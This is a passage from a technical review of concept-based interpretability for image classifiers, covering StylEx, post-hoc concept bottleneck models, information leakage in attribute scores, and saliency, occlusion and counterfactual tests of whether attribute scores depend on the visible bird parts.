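The generator is trained to produce an image that looks like the original and gets the same output from the classifier. A search then raises and lowers each number across many images and selects the one that changes the classifier's output most on average. It sets aside the images on which this change has a large effect, then repeats on the remaining images. The attributes have no names, so a person has to look at the altered images and describe what changed. For a classifier of perceived age, everyone in a small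 study used the word "glasses" to describe the top attribute.

The developers changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how many images changed label. The share was 25.0% for cats versus dogs, 66.7% for species of wild cat, 83.2% for perceived gender, 91.2% for diseased leaves, 93.9% for perceived age and 100% for a disease of the retina. For cats and dogs, 40 attributes were enough to change 94% of the labels.

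These shares aren't comparable with ELUDE's, because ELUDE counts outputs that attributes can predict, while StylEx counts outputs that a change to the image can reverse. Reversing an output is better evidence that the classifier responds to something in the change. But a label that flips after ten changes may not have originally depended on those ten properties, and the generator may alter more than the property a person notices.

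The result also depends on the generator. A generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy retinas, and the share of retina images that changed label fell from 100% to zero. The classifier was the same in both cases, so a failure to flip a label is weak evidence that an attribute doesn't matter.

### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

The methods above describe a classifier's decisions without taking part in them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead replace the classifier's final layer so that the label has to follow from attribute scores. The developer keeps the rest of the network and obtains one concept activation vector per attribute, using 50 pairs of images with and without the attribute. These images can come from a different dataset. The score for an attribute with vector c is

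score = (a · c) / ‖c‖²

where a is again the network's activations. A sparse linear label predictor then learns the label from the scores. If no labelled images exist, CLIP's embedding of the attribute's name can serve as the vector.

The replacement can change the labels, so this method no longer guarantees the same accuracy. To recover lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a side channel called a residual. The residual is a second linear model that receives all of a and learns to correct the remaining errors, while the attribute part stays fixed.

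| Dataset (measure) | Original | Attributes only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| COCO-Stuff (mean average precision) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

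The version without the residual lost 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous in describing it as comparable to the original everywhere except CIFAR-100. Their description is also generous for ISIC. The HAM10000 result is more impressive, because the version nearly matched the original with eight attributes that dermatologists use. On CIFAR-100, 527 attributes named in text and scored with CLIP reduced the loss from 18 points to 10.

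The accuracy of the residual version is no evidence about the attributes. Suppose the original classifier's last layer computes Wa, and the attribute part computes BCa, where C contains the attribute vectors and B the label predictor's weights. A residual with weights W − BC gives

BCa + (W − BC)a = Wa

This is exactly the original classifier, whatever attributes C contains. If the original total for a class is 5 and the attributes contribute 1.5, the residual contributes the remaining 3.5.

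Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mostly changes predictions that the attribute part gets wrong and has little effect on confident ones, though they acknowledge that it may dominate when the attributes are insufficient. On CIFAR-100, the residual raised accuracy by 16 points, so at least 16% of the images got the right label only because of information outside the named attributes.

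### Whether the scores measure the named attributes

Without the residual, the label depends only on the scores, so faithfulness depends on whether each score measures its attribute. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines the step from activations to scores as faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true attribute values on images from the model's intended task. If the network's activations contain little information about crests, the best crest score obtainable from them therefore counts as faithful even though it is often wrong.

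Schmalwasser and colleagues study both models whose attribute vectors come from another dataset and models trained on machine-made attribute labels, such as the label-free CBM. On CIFAR-100, these models were only marginally more accurate than models that used the same number of random directions instead of attributes. The earlier argument about random words required as many independent phrases as the embedding has numbers, but Schmalwasser and colleagues show that fewer can be enough. If a network has 2,000 activations that vary along only 50 directions, 50 random vectors are almost always enough to recover all the activations.

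The researchers used artificial images to measure faithfulness directly, because the shape, colour and texture of each object are known. The task was to sort single objects into 36 classes. To turn the model's scores into a class, they compared a label predictor trained on those scores with a fixed rule that is correct when the scores match the true attributes.

| Source of the attribute scores | Attribute accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
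|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the attribute | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the attribute | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns with the attribute | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
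| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't reveal whether the attribute scores are bad. The scores learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on such patterns but 77% accurate on the task's images, and the fixed rule then found the right class only 21% of the time. Attribute accuracy alone can also be misleading. Grounding DINO rarely detected these attributes, but most attributes are absent from any one object, so scores that are nearly always low can still be right most of the time.

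Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that unfaithfulness can occur without leakage. In an extreme case, a "red wing" score is 0 for every red-winged bird and 1 for every black-winged one. The score is wrong for every bird, but it carries exactly as much information about the species, and about every other attribute, as the true wing colour does. There is therefore no leakage under any of the definitions given earlier, and a test for leakage would miss the problem. A trained label predictor can reverse the sign of its weight and lose no accuracy, but a fixed rule fails.

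For attributes learned from another dataset, the researchers adapt a bound from earlier theory:

error on the task ≤ error on the other dataset + ½d + two further terms

The remaining terms account for the limited sample and for the error of the best single scoring method for both datasets, which is assumed to be negligible. The distance d is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart. If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is zero. If it is wrong 10% of the time, ½d is 0.8, and the bound rules out almost nothing because the error of a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The distance is more useful for comparing datasets. Its correlation with the actual errors was above 0.9 across pairs of the four image sets in the experiment, and computing it requires no attribute labels for the task.

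For machine-made labels, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Training can still recover the right scores if the label errors are uncorrelated with the network's activations, and random errors come close to this. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the average label is 0.75 when the attribute is present and 0.25 when it is absent, so rounding still gives the right answer. But if a labelling model labels a boat wherever there is water, its errors are systematic, and the boat score comes to respond to water.

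Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labelling models by the average correlation between errors and activations. Grounding DINO was the best of the three by this measure, at 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but the fixed rule did worst with its labels, so the correlation is a poor guide on its own. Grounding DINO was also at a disadvantage because it learned from natural photographs and had to label geometric shapes on a white background. Its labels for CUB agreed well with the reference annotations in the comparison by Debole and colleagues, so its failure here may not carry over to birds.

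## Experiments on hidden information in attribute scores

In the test with geometric shapes, a trained label predictor found the right class even when almost half of the attribute scores were wrong. The scores must therefore have carried information that the attributes' names did not describe. Experiments since 2021 have traced how such information gets into the scores, and several teams have tried to remove it without losing accuracy.

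### Odd or even from "is a 4" and "is a 5"

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave a CBM two attributes that could not help with its task. The model had to classify handwritten digits from MNIST as odd or even, and the attributes were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both attributes were therefore false for every image, so a label predictor that received the true attributes would be right only 50% of the time.

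The researchers used sequential training, and the finished model was right 69% of the time.

The label error never influenced g, the network that produces the scores, so joint training can't be the cause. The scores should all have meant "no", but they still varied with the shape of the digits. The images' first principal component, the direction in which the digits differ most, had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score. That component alone is enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

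This case is extreme because, with no 4s or 5s in the training data, the labels don't determine g's decision boundary. But the same thing happened in a synthetic task where the attributes did occur. Each data point had two input features and exactly one of three attributes, and about 60% of the points had a positive label.

| Label predicted from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True attributes | 74.5% |
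| Attribute scores between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Unbounded attribute scores | 95.9% |
| The two input features | 99.3% |

The true attributes support an accuracy of only 74.5%. Any accuracy above that comes from other information in the scores, and the amount of this information depends on design choices unrelated to the attributes, such as whether the scores are bounded. The 3.4-point difference between the last two rows therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by explaining decisions through attributes.

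### Distance from the boundary

A classifier for one attribute divides the inputs into two regions, and its score depends on how far an input is from the boundary between them. For a linear classifier, the logit is this distance multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 1, two images on the "present" side at distances of 0.5 and 2 get scores of 0.62 and 0.88. Both round to "present", but the soft scores also show how far each image is from the boundary. Each additional attribute adds a distance from another boundary, and together these distances can locate an image, much as distances from several landmarks locate a ship.

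Attribute scores can carry hidden information even when the attributes are meaningless. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and invented random attributes. For each attribute, they gave every pixel a random positive weight, added up the weighted pixels, and counted the attribute as present if the total was below a random threshold. The model again had to tell odd digits from even ones.

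| Number of random attributes | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that worked directly from the pixels reached 99%, so 100 soft scores preserved most of what the task needed.

Mahinpei and colleagues also conclude from the hard column that hard attributes can carry more information than intended. Their paper is the earlier work that Makonnen and colleagues cite for leakage in hard scores. However, the hard values in this comparison are apparently the true ones. If so, there is no leakage under the formal definitions, and the random attributes happen to predict the label. This isn't surprising for these digits, because with only positive weights, each attribute roughly measures whether a digit contains less than a certain amount of ink, and a 0 or a 6 usually takes more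 ink than a 1 or a 7.

Sequential training leaves the distances in the scores and lets the label predictor f learn to use them, so it doesn't prevent leakage. With independent training, f can't learn to do this; in the odd-or-even task, it would be trained on the same two zeros for every digit.

### A label that needs a missing attribute

With joint training, g can also learn to put useful information into the scores. To test this, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent random numbers x, y and z, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The label is "yes" if at least two are positive. The network receives seven non-linear functions of the numbers, such as x + sin x, and the attributes are the signs of x, y and z.

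For a model given only the signs of x and y, the label is certain when the signs agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the label depends on z and the model has to guess, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. (The paper gives a maximum of about 83%, which appears to be a slip.) A "yes" case and a "no" case are indistinguishable only if the signs disagree in both, which happens in a quarter of such pairs, and guessing ranks half of these correctly. The maximum AUC is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, which a network trained on the two true signs achieved.

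A jointly trained CBM with scores for only x and y reached an AUC of 0.999. Its x score predicted the sign of x with an AUC of 0.97, as it should, but it also predicted the sign of z with an AUC of 0.75. A score that measured only x would have had an AUC of 0.5 for z. An explanation of this model's decisions would name x and y but omit z, although the model was using it.

One possible remedy is to give the model a spare, unnamed unit, which might then encode the missing attribute. The spare unit did not do this reliably. Its AUC for the sign of z averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and in some runs it encoded information about x and y instead. The two named scores still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, down from 0.75 and close to the 0.64 and 0.66 measured when all three attributes had annotations. Even a complete list of attributes therefore did not reduce the AUC to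 0.5, the chance level.

Another remedy is to make the attribute representations uncorrelated. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, does this and rotates the network's internal space so that each attribute lies along its own axis. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to recognise digits below 4, aligned two axes with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". The model passed the method's own purity checks, but they could still predict each of the three attributes from any axis they examined.

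They give two reasons. First, the purity checks reduce each attribute's representation to one number, whereas the label predictor uses the whole representation. Second, two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, if one score is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero, but the first completely determines the second. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore suggest minimising the mutual information between representations when the attributes are independent. Attributes such as a crest and a red wing may occur together in nature, and minimising it for them would remove information that their representations should contain.

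### Scores for leakage

Measuring leakage requires a reference for how much information an attribute score should contain. Parisini and colleagues use the true attribute for this purpose. Their concepts-task leakage score for attribute i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the number of bits needed to identify it. The score is the excess information that the model's attribute score gives about the label, as a share of the information that identifies the label completely. The interconcept leakage score makes the corresponding comparison for two attributes:

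ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

In the earlier example with four species, the coded wing score carries 2 bits about the species and true wing colour carries 1, so the wing's CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If the model also has a correct hard crest score, the two scores share 1 bit, although the true attributes share none. The wing score has an entropy of 2 bits and the crest score has 1, so the ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model's overall CTL is the average over its attributes, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of attributes.

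Makonnen and colleagues' measure, I(Y;Ĉ|C), is zero for the same model. They estimate it by training two classifiers. The first predicts the label from the true attributes, and the second also receives the model's scores. If the first gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits, so the estimated leakage is 0.85 bits.

The leakage estimate depends on which classifiers are used to compute it. In tests on synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, estimates from boosted decision trees followed the true trend best. Estimates from random forests barely changed with the amount of leakage and were often negative, although the true quantity cannot be. Makonnen and colleagues have not validated the measure on real datasets.

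CTL examines one score at a time, so it misses information about the label that appears only when several scores are combined. I(Y;Ĉ|C) would include that information, but on CUB with class-level annotations it is zero for every possible model, because the 112 true attributes already identify the species. In that setting, CTL can still detect that an individual wing score carries too much information.

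Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores by replacing a model's attribute scores with the true attribute values. If f has learned to rely on hidden information, this replacement should lower its accuracy. They compared two jointly trained CBMs on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Both models predicted every attribute and label correctly, but with the true attribute values, one kept its 100% label accuracy and the other fell to about 33%. Both leakage scores were higher for the model whose accuracy fell.

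They then compared many models on eight datasets. The correlation between CTL and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant on all eight, including CUB (0.72) and a skin lesion dataset (0.49). For ICL, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 but was significant on only five. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did worse on most datasets, with a correlation of −0.06 on the skin lesions. This measure, which uses small networks to predict each attribute from the scores of the others, also gave hard, independently trained models about the same values as models with substantial leakage.

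### Low leakage without grounding

The reversed "red wing" score showed that a model can have zero leakage and still give false explanations. Measuring attribute accuracy would reveal that error, but neither check would detect a crest score that responds to foliage if crested birds always sit among foliage in the photographs. The score would then match the annotations perfectly and carry no excess information.

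On CUB, a network that recognises the species first and then outputs correct hard scores would also pass both checks. The leakage measures all compare scores with annotations and labels, and none uses the location of the evidence in the image. Testing whether a crest score depends on the crest requires hiding or altering parts of the photograph.

Parisini and colleagues deliberately studied only networks that can learn the attributes well. Their findings therefore concern what scores contain in addition to the attribute, and don't establish what happens when a network cannot recognise the attribute.

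### Which designs leak

Within these limits, Parisini and colleagues identified several design choices that increase leakage. The most obvious is a low weight λ on attribute errors in joint training. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero, and raising it further made training unreliable. On one synthetic dataset with λ at 10 or more, only three of five runs reached 90% task accuracy, and on another, leakage rose again.

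Scores expressed as logits leaked more than scores expressed as probabilities, and their minimum leakage was higher on every dataset. This fits the suspicion that leakage helped Koh and colleagues' logit-based bird models, although the comparison does not test those models directly.

An incomplete list of attributes increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the true rule was non-linear, a linear label predictor increased it in seven of nine comparisons, because the scores have to contain combinations of attributes that the predictor can't compute. A simple label predictor makes the last step of an explanation easier to read, but it can make the scores less faithful.

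Concept embedding models, which represent each attribute as a vector, leak information by design. Parisini and colleagues found that these models' task accuracy rose with how much information the vectors carried about the label, and was unrelated to attribute accuracy. Stronger attribute supervision didn't solve the leakage, because it made each vector more informative about the other attributes as well as its own.

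They also found a form of leakage specific to models trained with interventions. The vector for an attribute's true state can contain more information about the label than the vector for its false state. Choosing the "crest present" vector for a crested bird then helps partly because that vector contains more information about the species. This leakage appeared on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on the other three.

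### Hard scores predicted one after another

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove any information hidden in the values between, but ordinary hard scores also lose useful information about which attributes occur together. Suppose a blurred photograph shows one of two species, one with a red wing and a crest and the other with neither. A network that predicts each attribute separately gives both a probability of 0.5. This implies a probability of 0.25 for each of the four combinations, including two that never occur.

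In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed a different method, summarised by Makonnen and colleagues, in which the model predicts hard attributes one after another, taking the earlier predictions into account. In the example, it first predicts whether the wing is red, with a probability of 0.5. If the result is "red", it then predicts a crest with near certainty, so only the two real combinations remain. When a person corrects an attribute, a sampling procedure works out what the correction implies for the others. The drawback is that predicting attributes in sequence is slower.

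The design can also include a side channel of hard values for information that the named attributes lack. Rounding reduces how much of that information the named scores can carry, but as with other side channels, f may come to rely on this one instead of the attributes.

### Penalties during training

Other teams keep soft scores and change the training objective. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the total amount of information that the scores carry about the image. Training aims to maximise

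I(Z;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β × I(X;Ĉ)

where Z is the network's internal summary of the image X. In practice, the usual attribute and label errors stand in for the first two terms, and one of the two versions estimates the third directly. The researchers set β to 0.5 after a comparison of six values proved inconclusive.

The penalty applies equally to hidden information and information about the named attribute. If a wing score also encodes the crest, it may carry one more bit about the image and one more bit about the species. With β = 0.5, the extra bit adds 0.5 to the penalty but improves the label term by 1, so these two terms together favour leakage, and only the term for attribute errors discourages it.

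Galliamov and colleagues report less leakage in every kind of model they tested on CUB with the full attribute set. For a jointly trained soft CBM, the Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0 on a scale up to 100. But a hard, independently trained model, whose label predictor can't have learned to use hidden information, scored 3.77, which is worse than the soft model's reduced score. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence of less leakage, which is consistent with Parisini and colleagues' doubts about the measure.

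Their estimates of information flow raise another doubt, because the ordinary CBM retained more information about the image with the penalty than without it, although the penalty should reduce that information. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that without the penalty, the model discards too much, including information the task needs. That could explain the higher accuracy with the penalty, but it leaves unclear why leakage would fall.

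Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise leakage itself. Their model classifies news articles from a photograph and a short text. For each attribute, they add the loss

[(Î(Ĉᵢ;Y) − Î(Cᵢ;Y)) / H(Y)]²

which is CTL without the cut-off at zero, squared, so a score that carries too little information also counts as an error. Training needs an estimate that changes smoothly with the scores, so they replace the usual histogram with a smooth curve for each category. If scores near 0.8 are four times as common among sports articles as among all articles, a sports article with that score adds log₂ 4, or 2 bits, to the average.

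They also replace the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each attribute-category pair and adds up the results. People can still inspect each curve, and the predictor can represent, for example, that only a medium score favours a category. This partly addresses the problem with overly simple label predictors, but a sum of separate curves still can't represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two attributes", so the scores may still have to encode such combinations.

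A version without the leakage loss classified 98.1% of articles correctly, compared with 98.5% for a black-box classifier built on the same pretrained model. Moreau and colleagues report that the full method also matches black-box classifiers and sharply reduces leakage. But a low CTL is less convincing as independent evidence when the model was trained directly on CTL, because the model could move information into combinations of scores that CTL doesn't measure. The reference values are also a weakness, because a language model proposed the attributes and the "true" values are similarity scores from two pretrained models. If those scores already contain hidden information about the category, the loss trains the new model to preserve it.

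### How much accuracy depends on leakage

Galliamov and colleagues compare the task accuracies of several designs on three datasets. AwA2 is a later version of the animal dataset by Lampert and colleagues, and aPY contains everyday objects.

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box classifier | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |
| Soft scores, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% | 79.7% |
| The same with the information penalty | 72.6% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
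| Soft scores, independent training | 63.9% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| Hard scores, joint training | 65.0% | 85.3% | not given |
| Hard scores, independent training | 64.4% | 83.6% | not given |
| Hard scores, predicted one after another | 76.1% | 88.4% | 87.3% |

On CUB, joint training improved the soft model by 6.9 points and the hard model by only 0.6, so most of the benefit required values between 0 and 1. These values may contain hidden information, but they also express legitimate uncertainty. For example, a label predictor should give a crest score of 0.55 less weight than one of 0.99. Rounding removes this uncertainty along with any hidden information, so the drop from 70.8% to 65.0% can't be attributed to the loss of hidden information alone. On AwA2, the corresponding drop was 2.3 points.

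Predicting hard scores one after another gave higher accuracy than soft joint training on all three datasets. This is the best evidence in the comparison that a model can be accurate without soft scores, and it suggests that the information ordinary hard models lose includes which attributes occur together. The accurate hard model may still have leakage, since consistent mistakes can carry information too.

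The information penalty increased accuracy in all 14 comparisons on CUB (two versions of the penalty on seven models) and in eight of ten on aPY. On AwA2 it reduced accuracy in seven of 14, by up to 1.3 points, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of consistent improvement. Differences in training probably account for part of the large gap to the black-box classifier on CUB, because the black-box figure is about nine points higher than Koh and colleagues' and the soft joint CBM is about nine points lower than theirs.

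When the list of attributes is complete, accuracy need not depend on leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained label predictors on the true attributes and reached 100% accuracy on CUB with all 112 attributes and 99.9% on the skin lesions with all 18. In practice, models lose accuracy because of errors in recognising the attributes and because of how the label predictor handles them.

When the attribute list is incomplete, removing leakage necessarily lowers the accuracy of any model that is more accurate than the true attributes allow. In the task with three signs, a model without hidden information can't do better than 75%. The best label predictor that Parisini and colleagues trained on true values reached 83.6% with 22 of the 112 attributes on CUB, and 84.0% with 10 of the 18 skin-lesion attributes. When they trained soft CBMs on incomplete lists with a low λ, task accuracy stayed about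 as high as with complete lists. It fell when they raised λ, which left less room for leakage.

A model can leak even if its accuracy is below the maximum. All the attribute models in the table classify fewer than 83.6% of CUB's birds correctly, but any of them could still use hidden information to compensate for poorly recognised attributes.

Developers with attribute annotations can check whether the attributes are incomplete before they train an image model. Parisini and colleagues recommend training label predictors of increasing complexity on the true attributes. If even the most flexible one is not accurate enough, and no further annotations are available, they conclude that the task is unsuitable for an attribute-based model. Mahinpei and colleagues would first compare soft and hard scores. If soft scores predict the label much better, an expert can examine what else they contain and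 perhaps turn it into new named attributes.

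## Tests of whether attribute scores respond to the visible attribute

To test whether a "curved beak" score depends on the beak, which leakage measures can't show, researchers map the pixels that influence the score, hide the beak, or replace it with a different one.

### Locating the evidence behind a score

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained the same kinds of CBM as Koh and colleagues and drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences a score. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually blends from an image of random noise to the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way.

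Margeloiu and colleagues found that the saliency map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and that none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg for "leg colour". This happened even in photographs where the model predicted the attribute correctly, and it also happened in independently trained models. Joint training can't be the only cause, because with independent training the label error never reaches the network that produces the scores. However, the evidence is a few example photographs, and the researchers suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models.

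In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) used a count instead of examples, based on the body-part positions that workers had marked in CUB. For each photograph that shows an attribute, they made a saliency map of the attribute's score and drew a 90 × 90 pixel box around the map's strongest point. The score passes if the box contains the part that the attribute describes. If this happens in 20 of 100 photographs of birds with a grey forehead, "grey forehead" gets 20%. The model's result is the average over all attributes.

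They repeated the test with eight image networks. The table shows two of them, ResNet-34 and Swin-S.

| Model | Right part, ResNet-34 | Species accuracy, ResNet-34 | Right part, Swin-S | Species accuracy, Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box classifier | none | 82.3% | none | 83.4% |
| CBM | 21.1% | 79.1% | 11.7% | 81.5% |
| Label-free CBM | 32.3% | 79.8% | 12.0% | 81.2% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 36.9% | 80.5% | 12.7% | 82.2% |
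| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.5% | 81.1% | 42.4% | 83.7% |

Across the eight networks, the ordinary CBM's strongest evidence was near the right part 11.7% to 26.2% of the time. If the photographs were 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, the box covered 16% of each image, so the lowest results are no better than placing the box at random.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because a standard network averages its features over the whole image before predicting the attributes. Their own model compares each location with 2,000 learned patterns (prototypes) and predicts the attributes from each prototype's best match in the image. Extra training terms keep the features aligned with positions in the image and encourage attributes of the same body part to rely on the same region. The model's evidence was near the right part 42.4% to 70.5% of the time, and its species accuracy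 was never more than 1.2 points below the black-box classifier's and sometimes exceeded it. The comparison favours their model because its training acted directly on the maps that the test uses, while the maps for the other models came from a separate saliency method.

### Hiding the part

A more direct test is to hide the part and see whether the score changes. When Huang and colleagues removed the head from one photograph, an ordinary CBM's probability for a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

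A black patch can disturb a network wherever it is placed, so a test that covers part of an image needs a control. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) measured how much an attribute's score changed when they covered the part it describes and when they covered an unrelated part. A score based on the visible attribute should change a lot in the first case and little in the second.

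| Model and images | Change with own part covered | Change with unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CBM, CUB birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model, CUB birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The simple shapes are triangles and squares in fixed places, and each varies independently, so one shape can't be predicted from another. (The paper's table includes covering-test figures for the shapes, although its caption says the team skipped that test.) On the birds, covering the part an attribute describes had only slightly more effect than covering a different part. A model could still predict the colour of a tail it couldn't see, presumably from the head and body. Filling the covered patches with average colours instead of black gave similar results.

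Raman and colleagues count the small changes in the concept embedding model's scores as an improvement, but by their own criterion a score should change when the part it describes disappears. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* takes the same figures as a sign that the scores are insensitive to the part, which is the more natural reading.

In a harsher test, Raman and colleagues searched for the change to the rest of the image that would alter a score the most. On the simple shapes, these changes shifted the scores of seven-layer networks by more than 0.9 on average, even though the networks recognised every shape. But the good result for shapes in the table also came from a seven-layer network. The search therefore measures how vulnerable a score is to deliberate tampering more than it shows what evidence the score normally depends on.

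Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, blacked out parts of images to test models whose attributes come from a language model. On CUB, the attribute scores kept 87% of their value in a label-free CBM, 90% in VLG-CBM, and 79% in the researchers' own model, which uses CLIP during training to match image patches to attributes. Their model's species accuracy was 75.2%, between the other two models' accuracies of 73.2% and 76.5%.

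VLG-CBM's result is surprising because its attribute scores for CUB were fairly accurate in Debole and colleagues' comparison. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the problem, since a score that fell from 0.86 to 0.5, which is undecided, would still keep 58% of its value. Jeon and colleagues also don't report a control in which they covered an unrelated part.

### Giving a bird a different attribute

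Covering a part makes the picture unnatural, and it may be reasonable to infer the hidden part from the rest of the bird. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 38,400 generated pictures of CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the yellow-crowned blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps they averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures wherever these were similar, then gradually let the pictures develop separately. They used a vision-language model and human annotators to help remove pictures in which the replacement had failed.

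For the altered blue jay, a CBM still predicted exactly the attributes listed for blue jays, including a blue crown. CBMs trained with class-level or image-level labels failed to detect the new attributes reliably, as did several leading vision-language models. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer attributes from the species. The test makes this shortcut especially easy, because the researchers kept only species that a classifier had recognised in every sample picture from the generator. Some of the errors may also come from unfamiliar features of generated images.

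### Why class-level labels reward recognising the species

Suppose a branch hides the crest in a photograph with the class-level label "crest". One network bases its score on whether the crest is visible and outputs 0.05, while another identifies the species and outputs 0.95. The usual training loss for an attribute labelled present is −ln(score), which is 3.0 for the first network and 0.05 for the second. Training therefore favours the network whose score doesn't depend on the crest being visible.

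Attributes can stand in for one another even when every part is visible. Suppose that a network recognises s other attributes perfectly, that each of them is present in at least a share β of the images, and that each, when present, predicts a white tail with an error of at most α. Raman and colleagues give a bound by which some network can then predict the white tail from those attributes alone, with an error of at most

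α + (1 − β)ˢ

With five such attributes, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.08. The second term is the chance that none of the five is present, assuming they occur independently.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary CBMs can use the right evidence if the data require it. Each picture in the study shows three playing cards. The attributes are the individual cards, and the label is the type of poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations and each picture had its own accurate annotations, saliency maps placed 70% to 80% of the positive influence on the right card for most attributes.

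In another version, every hand of a given type contained the same three cards. The two and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so a model could predict both from either one. Attribute accuracy was 99.99%, but most of the maps pointed to the wrong areas. The failures on CUB therefore don't show that CBMs can't ground attributes, but attributes in bird photographs rarely vary independently.

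### What the attributes of each photograph can support

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels for the usual 112 attributes with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image-attribute pairs, and on about 84% if only annotations that the workers marked as "definitely" count. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent.

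The auditors argue that a model whose predictions depended on the visible evidence would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time. Common models match about 95%, so they must partly predict what is typical of the species. But some of the disagreement between the workers' annotations and the class-level labels comes from workers' mistakes, so a model that correctly identified the visible attributes might match more than 82%. CBMs trained on the workers' annotations matched the class-level labels of new photographs 84% of the time and the workers' annotations only 80%, as one would expect if training averages out some of the mistakes.

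The auditors also trained three types of classifier to name the species in each photograph from its annotated attributes alone. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, whereas common attribute models exceed 70%. Parisini and colleagues reached 100% with all 112 true attributes, but they must have used class-level lists, in which each species has its own unique set of attributes.

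The auditors treat 37.5% as a reference point, not a strict ceiling. The workers' annotations are noisy, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out details such as how curved a beak is. The classifiers also had only about 24 training examples per species, so more data might have raised the figure.

### Species information outside and inside the scores

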